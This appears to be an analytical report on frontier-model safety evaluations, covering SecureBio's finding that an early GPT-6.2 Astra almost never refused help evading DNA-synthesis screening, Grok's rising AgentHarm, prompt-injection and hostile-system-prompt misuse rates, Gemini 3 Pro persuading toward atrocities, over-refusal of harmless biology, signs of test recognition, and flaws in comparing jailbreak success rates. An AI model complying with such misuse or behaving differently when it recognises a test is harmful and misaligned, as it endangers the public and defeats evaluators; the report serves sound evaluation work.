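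Some of the agent tests are nearly saturated. In two sets of simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.998 on one set and 0.985 on the other, while Astra scored 0.992 and 0.997. On cybersecurity conversations from ChatGPT, Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor, 0.970 against 0.983.

OpenAI also tested its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on these, an improvement that a test of isolated questions couldn't have shown.

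A chart in the card plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra beats GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both. The exception is biology, where Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests in OpenAI's own test, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested both models with safeguards on and found a larger increase in wrongful refusals. Astra's system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

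## GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: a regression found before release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In late October, SecureBio had tested an early version of the new Astra and found that it almost never refused a dangerous biology task that earlier OpenAI models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which SecureBio also tested before the release.

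### From first access to release in 22 days

The dates come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a public summary of a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | OpenAI gives SecureBio access to the model |
| October 30 | SecureBio delivers its preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions as candidates for launch |
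| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes its summary |

OpenAI took a week to supply the updated versions, and SecureBio had another week to check them. The final report arrived four days before the launch, which would have left little time for a second repair if the first had failed.

OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its own methods. SecureBio still depended on OpenAI to provide the launch candidates, which it received 11 days before the release. Its results therefore apply to the released versions only if OpenAI made no relevant changes after that.

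### Three levels of protection

OpenAI supplied versions of Astra with three levels of protection. At one level, it turned off the biological classifiers (system-level filters that block dangerous requests), leaving only the refusals trained into the model. A "railfree" version, which Anthropic would call helpful-only, had neither classifiers nor trained refusals for biology. Other versions had the full safeguards used in production.

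The fault appeared on a benchmark about DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and the benchmark tests whether a model will help someone evade that screening.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off, first version | yes | no | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | yes | no | 100% |
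| Railfree | no | no | 0% |
| Production safeguards (three configurations) | yes | yes | 100% |

On this task, the first version behaved almost like the railfree one. Its refusal training had almost no effect, whereas GPT-6 Astra, with its classifiers off, had refused every request.

Classifiers blocked every request to the production versions throughout the assessment. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have recorded 100% refusal in both October and November and missed the regression. A developer that publishes only product-level results could lose a layer of protection without any change in its figures.

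SecureBio's access has expanded since the summer. OpenAI turned the classifiers off for SecureBio's whole assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio tested the production safeguards only after the model's limited release. With GPT-6.2, SecureBio could compare the layers of safeguards before launch.

### What the model did when it didn't refuse

The model refused 2.1% of the requests, but some of its other replies replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and kept helping. These replies resemble the safe completions that OpenAI has trained its models to give since GPT-5, and a grader that looked only for dangerous content might have passed some of them.

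SecureBio accepted that the substitution can reduce the direct risk, but objected that the remaining help could still serve a harmful purpose. This is a good objection, because removing dangerous material from an answer works less well when the danger is in the method than when it is in the material itself. The updated version refused every request, so OpenAI seems to have stopped giving partial help on this task.

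The importance of the missing refusals also depends on how well the model could do the task. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on it, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version, so the model had kept nearly all of its predecessor's ability when it lost the refusals. These scores may overstate the practical danger. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree version of that older model usually found an approach that was already known and would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

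On the Virology Capabilities Test, the first GPT-6.2 version scored about 61% with classifiers off, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of such scores, so a model that refused half the questions and got 61% of the rest right would still score 61%. The score measures knowledge, and a user of the finished product might get much less help.

In a more open-ended exercise, OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a railfree model for ideas, as an adversary without specialized knowledge might. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats, according to a passage from OpenAI's system card reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous. The experts' conclusion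 is reassuring about the invention of new weapons, but it is less relevant to SecureBio's benchmark, where the task is already defined and the model did well.

### What the trained refusals add to the classifiers

OpenAI protects its models in several layers, which its account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards lists as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and later detection and disruption of harmful use. OpenAI had invested further in trained refusals for GPT-6 Astra, so the regression in that model's successor affected a layer it had just strengthened.

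The value of two layers is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of harmful attempts that get past the classifiers, and let *r* be the share of those attempts that the model then refuses. The share that succeeds is

*a*(1 − *r*)

Suppose that 5% of attempts get past the classifiers. If the model refuses 2.1% of those, as the first version did on the benchmark, 4.9% of all attempts succeed, and the trained refusals have contributed almost nothing. If the model refuses all of them, none succeed. (The 5% is invented.)

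This calculation probably overstates how well the updated version resists misuse. Many attempts that get past a classifier will have wording that hides their purpose, and the same wording may also get past the model. If the model refused every plain request but only 60% of the disguised ones that got past the classifiers, 2% of all attempts would succeed. SecureBio's 100% with classifiers off is the rate for the benchmark's requests, so it may not equal *r*, the rate for requests that have already got past a filter.

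SecureBio gives two reasons for wanting trained refusals as well as classifiers. Attackers may find jailbreaks that get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may turn the classifiers off for customers with trusted access. For those customers, *a* is 100% and the trained refusals are the only layer that acts before the model answers. The first version would have refused them on this task about one time in fifty. A vetted biologist is much less likely to be dangerous than an anonymous user, but someone could steal the biologist's account.

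### How OpenAI described the problem

According to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance". The commentary lists this among the main safety points in the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI's account differs from SecureBio's in two ways. SecureBio reported on Astra, while OpenAI changed both Astra and Sol. SecureBio also described a model that rarely refused the benchmark's requests, while OpenAI described models that had become easier to jailbreak. A model can have either fault without the other. It might refuse a plain request but comply with a jailbreak, or it might comply with the plain request, so the user doesn't need a jailbreak.

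The two accounts may still describe the same fix. The updated version arrived after SecureBio's preliminary findings, and a change to the refusal boundary for high-risk requests would explain the jump from 2.1% to 100%. But OpenAI may also have found a wider problem in its own tests. It wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, that it tests its models against jailbreaks discovered in earlier rounds, so it already had a way to look for such a problem. It also called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The next model evidently lacked some of that robustness, at least before the adjustment.

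A refusal boundary separates requests that a model should answer from requests that it should decline. Moving the boundary is different from making the model harder to trick, though it can help indirectly. If the boundary is further from the most dangerous material, a jailbreak that pushes the model slightly past it will do less harm. But an attacker who can push the model far past the boundary will still reach that material.

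OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a more cautious boundary, covering more dual-use subjects, to users flagged as potentially high risk. It might have adapted this ability for GPT-6.2, retrained the refusals, or changed the instructions that accompany the model. Changing the instructions would protect only the products that include them.

Mowshowitz writes that the regressions in jailbreak resistance were "partly mitigated". On SecureBio's benchmark, by contrast, the recovery was complete.

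### Does the repair extend beyond the benchmark?

The process worked as a check on one known fault. SecureBio reported the missing refusals within four days of getting access, OpenAI supplied a corrected version a week later, and the production classifiers blocked the benchmark's requests throughout. Both organizations then publicly disclosed the regression, though they could have published only the final scores.

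Whether the model now refuses other dangerous biology requests is much less certain. A broad repair would have taught it to refuse dangerous biology in general, while a narrow one would have taught it to refuse help with evading DNA screening. Either would produce a score of 100% on this benchmark. Bayes' rule shows how little the score therefore tells us:

odds of a broad repair after the test = odds before × P(score if broad) / P(score if narrow)

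Both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds hardly change. A different test could change them. If a broad repair had a 90% chance of passing a test on some other dangerous subject, and a narrow repair had a 30% chance, a pass would turn even odds into three to one in favor of a broad repair. (These percentages are invented.)

More requests of the same kind wouldn't solve this. A refusal rate of 2.1% requires at least 47 requests, with one refused. Even with only 47, chance can't plausibly explain a rise from one refusal to 47. By the rule of three, refusing all 47 requests, if they are independent, is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. With 470 requests, all refused, that limit would fall to about 0.6%, but it would still apply only to requests like those in the benchmark.

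SecureBio's results for older models are a reason for doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the screening task outright with its classifiers off. After the model's limited release, SecureBio also tested it on BioTIER, which includes harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. It refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. GPT-6 Astra also had a perfect record on the screening task, and it refused 82.9% on what appears to be the same BioTIER test. The two models therefore had the same screening score but differed by about 17 points on a broader test, and neither came close to 100% on it even with production safeguards.

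Part of this gap may come from disagreement about what a model should refuse. SecureBio decides which BioTIER prompts count as high-risk, and OpenAI may deliberately permit some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better by OpenAI's own standard. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that the model scored 0.954 on severe-threat biology and chemistry prompts in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Sol. Even so, a perfect score on the screening benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on other tests.

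Manual testing can detect problems that a fixed benchmark misses, because an expert can follow up on a suspicious answer. In the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, SecureBio's experts questioned a railfree version, which showed what the model could do but not what its trained refusals would prevent. With GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's virologists also tested how willing the different versions were to answer high-risk questions. These tests are a better way to judge the fix than rerunning the benchmark that exposed the regression.

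OpenAI's description suggests that the weakness extended beyond DNA screening, since it mentions high-risk requests in general and OpenAI adjusted both models. If so, a narrow repair would fix only the part that SecureBio had already found and leave most of the weakness in place. A narrow repair would be enough if Astra had lost its refusals only on DNA screening, perhaps because it treated the task as ordinary programming work. The partial recovery in jailbreak resistance suggests that at least some of the weakness remained at launch.

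On this evidence, the repair clearly restored the model's refusals of requests like those in SecureBio's benchmark, but it may not have restored them across biology. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which is another reason not to rely heavily on one perfect score.

### How to test a repair

In its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It could take the same approach to dangerous subjects by repairing the model with some kinds of request, then testing it with the classifiers off on kinds it left out of the training.

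The number of different subjects matters more here than the number of prompts. Suppose a narrow repair leaves a model that still helps with half of all other dangerous subjects. The chance that it passes tests on five of these other subjects, chosen at random, is (1/2)^5, or about 3%, so five subjects would probably be enough to detect the problem. If the model fails on only a tenth of subjects, a tester would need 29 subjects to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

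The evaluator should also keep some of these subjects secret from the developer. SecureBio had to describe the fault so that OpenAI could fix it, and after that SecureBio's benchmark was no longer an independent check on this weakness. This is true even if OpenAI never trained on the benchmark's requests, because knowing the subject was enough to target a fix.

A test of the repair should also include harmless biology requests, because extending refusals to more subjects can easily block legitimate work. GPT-6 Astra had already refused more of SecureBio's harmless requests than its predecessor did.

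Stricter protection doesn't have to make a model less helpful on permitted prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that the trade-off between refusing too little and too much is real but limited, and that a clearer line between dangerous and harmless knowledge would probably reduce it. While SecureBio was finishing the paper, Google added filters to Gemini 3.1 Pro that raised its refusals of dangerous prompts by almost 30% without reducing its help on permitted ones. Because that improvement came from filters around the model, it doesn't show that OpenAI could make its trained refusals stricter with as little loss of helpfulness.

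The Gemini result also shows that a developer can change a product's safeguards considerably within three months, so a pre-release score may soon be out of date. Trained refusals can change with every new model. GPT-6 Astra refused the screening task every time, but an early version of its successor almost never did. OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5 Instant's gore and sexual-content scores also carried over only partly to GPT-5.6 Sol. The next Astra will therefore need the same test with its classifiers off, even if GPT-6.2's fix was broad.

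## Grok and Gemini: absolute rates and changes from the last model

SecureBio could call GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals a regression because it had run the same benchmark on the previous model with the same safeguards off. xAI prints a rate for nearly every misuse test, but the rates are often hard to compare across Grok models because the prompts, the instructions or the metric changed between model cards. For Google's Gemini models, the clearest evidence of a regression comes from outside researchers.

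### AgentHarm and the early Grok cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). The card that followed in August introduced the misuse tests that xAI used for the next eight months. One was AgentHarm, a public benchmark that gives a model tools and asks it to carry out openly malicious jobs, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. AgentHarm can also add jailbreaks, but xAI's published results are for the plain requests.

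xAI is vague about how it scores the test. In its Grok 4 card, xAI describes AgentHarm as measuring how often a model completes the jobs, then calls the result an "answer rate". If a model took on 30 jobs out of 100 and finished 20, its completion rate would be 20%, but it would have failed to refuse 30%. The distinction matters because a more capable agent finishes more of the jobs it starts, so its completion rate can rise even if it is no more willing to help. xAI also describes the results in terms of willingness and refusals, which suggests that it counts the jobs the model didn't refuse.

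The table below combines the Grok 4 results with those in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Each figure is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, so lower is better.

| Model | Card | Plain questions | Jailbreak in user's message | Jailbreak in system prompt | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (for developers) | August 2025 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
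| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | September 2025 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 7% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | April 2026 | 0% | 2% | 0% | not reported |

The rise on plain questions from zero for Grok 4 to 7% for Grok 4.1 Thinking isn't evidence of a regression, because Grok 4's result covers only English prompts. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier results had left out the other five languages in the test set. It corrected the error and warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with the old ones. If the six languages had equal numbers of prompts and Grok 4.1 Thinking answered none of the English ones, it would have answered about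 8.4% of the rest.

Grok 4.20's rate of zero would be a large improvement on Grok 4.1's if xAI again tested all six languages. The card describes the set as multilingual but doesn't mention the earlier error.

Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain requests but only 2% of jailbroken ones, probably because xAI changed what it counted. For Grok 4, xAI added jailbreaks to the same set of requests and measured how many the model answered. For Grok 4.1, it measured whether jailbreaks made the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused. If so, someone who asked plainly and then tried a jailbreak on every refusal would get answers to about 9% of the requests (7% plus 2% of the remaining 93%).

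### Did Grok 4.20 become easier to misuse?

On AgentHarm, Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the malicious tasks, more than twice the 14% rate for Grok 4.1 Thinking and more than seven times the rate for the non-thinking version. The thinking version is the fairer comparison because Grok 4.20 is a reasoning model. xAI doesn't report how many tasks it ran, but if it ran at least 50 independent tasks per model, the rise from 14% to 30% is unlikely to be due to chance.

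A change in the system prompt could explain it, though. xAI put its refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt and found that this made the model less likely to carry out harmful agentic requests. Grok 4 Fast and the coding model in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) both had a fixed safety prompt that came before anything a developer wrote. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt. It says it trained Grok 4.20 to reason about the refusal policy, but it doesn't say which system prompt it used for AgentHarm. If that prompt left out the policy, the 30% is partly due to the missing instructions.

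The prompt-injection results fit this explanation. The attack success rate on xAI's test rose from 5% for Grok 4.1 Thinking to 33% for Grok 4.20, and xAI had said the system prompt made Grok 4 more robust on that test. But weaker safety training for agents could also have produced both results. xAI could test which explanation is right by running Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 with identical instructions.

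xAI does not comment on the rise in the AgentHarm rate. It says that Grok 4.20 "refuses most requests" on the test, exactly as it had said of Grok 4.1, and the phrase is true of both models.

xAI comments on how results changed from its last model in an automated audit that it built on Petri 2.0, a tool published by Anthropic. It reports how often each model cooperated with misuse in the scenarios designed to test for it. Anthropic instead averages over all investigations, so conversations about other subjects dilute its figure.

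| Cooperation with misuse | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Agent, with a system prompt encouraging misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

xAI says that Grok 4.20 generally cooperated with misuse less than Grok 4.1 and about as much as Grok 4. It also says the model became more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse, as a side effect of following system prompts better. This is plausible, because a model that obeys a legitimate business more closely may also obey a criminal one. The hostile prompt made no difference to Grok 4 but raised Grok 4.20's rate by 14 points.

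The audit is better evidence of change than AgentHarm because xAI published results for all three models together. It suggests that Grok 4.20, as an agent, is mostly vulnerable to misuse by whoever writes the system prompt. When xAI published the card, the public could use the model through xAI's consumer apps. Users of the Grok 4 website could not write a system prompt, so the risk would be greater in a version that developers could build on.

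### What the input filter covers

xAI's AgentHarm results say little about its input filter, because fraud, harassment and most cybercrime fall outside the subjects it blocks (biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material). When it released the Grok 4 card, xAI considered its refusal policy sufficient protection against hacking, since the model was still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out whole attacks.

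xAI published the filter's error rates with Grok 4.1. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and a share of the chemical ones that rounds to zero. When xAI added attacks designed to get past the filter, the miss rates rose to 20% and 12%. xAI calls these attacks prompt injections, although the aim here is to sneak the attacker's own request past a safeguard.

The card gives no over-refusal rate for the filter, so the 3% alone doesn't show how well the filter separates dangerous biology from ordinary biology. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI says again that the filter stops almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, but no longer publishes the error rates.

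### New tests for Grok 4.5 and 4.6

SpaceXAI (a name xAI now also uses) left AgentHarm out of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July. The company replaced most of its misuse tests and gave no results for earlier Grok models on the new ones, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4.5 fixed the weakness behind Grok 4.20's 30% result.

Grok 4.5 answered 1.1% of the harmful questions in the new general refusal test, while Grok 4.20 answered about 0% in the old one. Both tests use the same six languages, but the old questions showed clear criminal intent, and in some of the new ones the intent is well hidden. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Grok 4.5 is worse.

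SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) is easier to use because it lists the previous model's rates beside the new ones. The figures are again the share of harmful requests that the model helped with or failed to refuse.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful questions | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
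| Long conversations with jailbreaks | not reported | 1.0% |
| Harmful and dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Dangerous biology questions | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Dangerous chemistry questions | 3.3% | 0.0% |

SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 generally refuses more reliably than Grok 4.5 and cites the general questions as part of the evidence, but the models differ by only 0.17 points on those questions. If the two models had answered separate samples, each sample would need about 27,000 questions to make that difference statistically significant. xAI's earlier refusal set had several thousand. A paired comparison would need fewer, but SpaceXAI publishes neither the number of questions nor a margin of error.

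Grok's failure rate on StrongReject, the jailbreak test that OpenAI used for GPT-5, rose by a factor of 2.6. A rise that large would be statistically significant with about 350 independent prompts per model. SpaceXAI doesn't discuss the rise, except to say that it monitors and patches remaining failures.

The fall on standard jailbreaks may not come from a like-for-like comparison. SpaceXAI had already reported the 0.73% figure for Grok 4.5 in July, and it describes its set of jailbreaks as continuously updated. If it reused the July figure instead of retesting Grok 4.5, the two models may have faced different attacks.

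Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI corrected several results, including those for hacking requests and self-harm. The list of changes includes the affected tests but not their old scores, so a reader without the first version can't tell whether the corrections made the model look better or worse.

The perfect biology score also depends on the questions. According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 refused only 59.2% of the dangerous biology tasks in a test by LatchBio, an outside biology software company, and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. LatchBio disguises its dangerous requests, which probably explains much of the gap between this refusal rate and the perfect score. LatchBio also found that the version of Grok 4.6 then in use did significantly better than versions it had tested earlier, and it attributed the performance mainly to the model itself, not to input classifiers.

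In September, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 with what it called an entirely new set of safeguards. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model let through 3.3% of risky dual-use hacking prompts. The rate for Grok 4.6 was 6.9%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because SpaceXAI had moved from version 0.2 of the hacking test to version 0.3. SpaceXAI also calls Grok 4.7 the strongest model it has tested on refusals and jailbreak resistance, but gives no rate for either.

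### Gemini 3 Pro and persuasion toward harm

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports absolute rates for Gemini on a kind of misuse that ordinary refusal tests can miss. Models that almost always refuse to help with a crime may still agree to persuade someone else to commit it. The test, from the research organization FAR.AI, prompts a model to persuade someone of a view and measures how often it tries. The topics fall into six categories and range from harmless matters of taste to recruiting terrorists.

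In August 2025, the team tested twelve models from five developers. The most cautious model attempted persuasion on about a quarter of the clearly harmful topics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 35%. In the February 2026 update, Gemini 3 Pro complied without a jailbreak with almost every request, including those on mass murder, torture, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. Only two older, smaller models had complied more often on these topics.

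OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had attempt rates near zero on the same topics. They also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to argue for undermining human control, which earlier models had almost never refused. Kowal and colleagues conclude that developers have the technical ability to reduce this kind of compliance to almost nothing. The results for these two models support that conclusion, at least for the requests tested.

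The update does not state how many topics the clearly harmful category contains or which grader decided whether a reply was an attempt, so the rates' margin of error is hard to estimate. But chance would be unlikely to explain a rise from 35% to nearly 100% in any test of reasonable size.

The amount of reasoning matters much more. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics at the low reasoning setting, but on about 25% at the high setting, which is below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35%. The headline result matches the rate at the low setting, and the update doesn't give the reasoning setting behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure, so part of the regression may come from comparing different configurations. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting, so more reasoning doesn't lower the rate for every model.

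Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, Gemini 3 Pro still complied on 75% of the topics. The instructions were in the system prompt, so the test is closer to xAI's audit with a hostile system prompt than to an ordinary chat.

### Google's account of the same model

Google found a change in the same direction. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had a greater propensity for manipulation than earlier models, but that Google had seen no evidence that this made the model more effective at manipulating people. Kowal and colleagues consider their results consistent with Google's. Their update includes no reply from the company.

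Google's finding on effectiveness doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding on attempts, because the two sources measured related but different things. FAR.AI's test counts attempts to argue for an extreme act, whether or not they are convincing. Google also measured belief change, which depends on how persuasive the model is. Even the two measures of willingness may differ, because a model can manipulate someone about a trivial choice or argue openly for something terrible.

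It is also less reassuring than it sounds. The average odds of belief change roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but some of the error bars covered almost the whole chart. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is both more willing to persuade and better at it. Google's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model became better at persuasion or didn't improve.

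A doubling of the odds also leaves out the starting level. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so doubling them gives a new probability of

2*p* / (1 + *p*)

If the odds doubled, the share of people who changed their minds could have risen from 2% to 3.9%, or from 50% to 67%. The second change involves far more people, but a reader who knows only that the odds doubled can't tell which one occurred.

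A developer that reports a change in only one unit can also make it look moderate or very large, depending on the unit. If Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate was 90%, up from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35%, the rate rose by 55 percentage points, or 2.6-fold, and the odds rose 17-fold. If the developer published either absolute rate with a clearly labeled change, readers could calculate the other rate.

A reported change also depends on which version of the older model the developer used as the baseline. Google released several versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro during 2025, and Kowal and colleagues found that the attempt rate on harmful topics varied greatly between them, with no overall trend. The same Gemini 3 Pro results would show a much larger regression when compared with a cautious version than with a compliant one.

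## The same tests run on several developers' models

If one tester sends the same requests to every model and grades all the replies the same way, no developer can choose its own questions, scoring rule or baseline. FAR.AI ran its persuasion test this way and found Gemini 3 Pro far more compliant than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results can still mislead if the grader makes more mistakes on one model than on another, if the models run with different safeguards, or if some of them recognize the test.

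### When attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. To define such a quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as a harmful reply, which harmful goals the attackers have, what resources they can use and how repeated attempts count. The second, measurement validity, requires that the requests and the grader capture what the tester set out to measure.

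Published comparisons often lack coherence. Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that their new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. They collected 392 replies to each request for the new method and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, but they collected only one reply to each request for the established method. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so comparing the two rates reveals little about which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

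They also tried plain requests, without a jailbreak, on a smaller Llama 2 model. With 50 replies to each request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues ran 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, and the best method scored 88% on the same Llama 2 model. The graders weren't identical, but most of that method's apparent success may have come from repetition.

The test requests can also be flawed. Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks were very effective at getting around OpenAI's ban on political uses of its models. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category, they found one clear violation of the policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. A model that answered all ten would get an attack success rate of 100%, even though OpenAI might not object to most of the replies.

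Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Let *α* be the true share of replies that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected attack success rate is

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Suppose two models each give harmful replies to half of the requests, and the grader classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, that model is scored as giving harmful replies to 46% of requests. If the grader catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model, that model's score is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each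 model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Grader errors of this kind affected the first exchange of safety tests between two leading developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's public models, and both relaxed some of their system-level safeguards to let the tests run. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering.

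For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions from StrongReject, each in about 20 disguised versions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly the easiest to jailbreak. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that grading mistakes caused most of this gap. The grader tended to make mistakes when a model declined indirectly or steered the user toward something harmless, which the Claude models did more often. In one case, it passed Sonnet 4 for bluntly refusing to help a landlord discriminate but failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully.

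OpenAI's choice of metric probably made these errors matter more. The score averages only the most harmful tenth of a model's replies, about 120 out of 1,200. If a model handled every attempt safely but the grader marked 60 of its replies as completely harmful, the average over all 1,200 replies would fall from 1 to 0.95, while the average over the worst 120 would fall to 0.5.

The manual review is good evidence that the ranking of Claude below o3 was unreliable. It doesn't show that the models were equally safe, because OpenAI published no corrected scores. If the reviewers read only replies the grader had marked as failures, they would have missed any harmful replies it had passed.

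OpenAI found that the Claude models sometimes withstood an attack apparently because they didn't understand it. A more capable successor might understand the same request and answer it.

In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor and withhold the answers, then tried to talk it into revealing them. Sonnet 4 with its reasoning turned off did very well and beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of developer instructions that Claude models lack, so OpenAI left that layer out of the main comparison. When OpenAI included the layer, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving it out gives every model the same conditions but is less like how a business would use OpenAI's models.

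Anthropic tested the same models with an early form of its automated audit. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarizes the results, reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with misuse. Those three models gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little or no persuasion. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3, while Opus 4 was somewhat easier to misuse.

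The two companies' results agree on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not on o4-mini, which was among the most robust models in OpenAI's jailbreak test and among the weakest in Anthropic's audit. VentureBeat missed this difference when it reported that both companies had found o4-mini and other reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models susceptible to misuse.

Both results for o4-mini may be correct, because the tests represent different attackers. OpenAI disguised questions from a fixed list. Anthropic's auditor could hold a long conversation and write a permissive system prompt, and o4-mini often complied under those conditions.

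Part of the difference could also come from Anthropic's set-up, which didn't follow OpenAI's recommendations for running its models and may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. But o3 is a reasoning model, and it did well. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the results, which could have favored Claude. This seems unlikely to have decided the ranking, since o3 did better than Opus 4 on most of the behaviors tested.

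Anthropic's audit also measured wrongful refusals. In extreme edge cases, o3 wrongly refused about 4% of requests, the highest rate of any model tested. Sonnet 4 wrongly refused less than 1%, though it resisted misuse about as well as o3.

OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the companies published their findings on August 27, so the exchange was more useful for finding faults in the tests than for choosing a model.

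### Petri 2.0 and its three graders

Anthropic designed its main audit specifically for Claude models. To compare Claude Opus 4.6 with competitors' models, it used Petri 2.0, a smaller, open-source version that works with any developer's models. Anyone can run it and check the results, but public scenarios make it easier for a developer to train on the test, deliberately or not.

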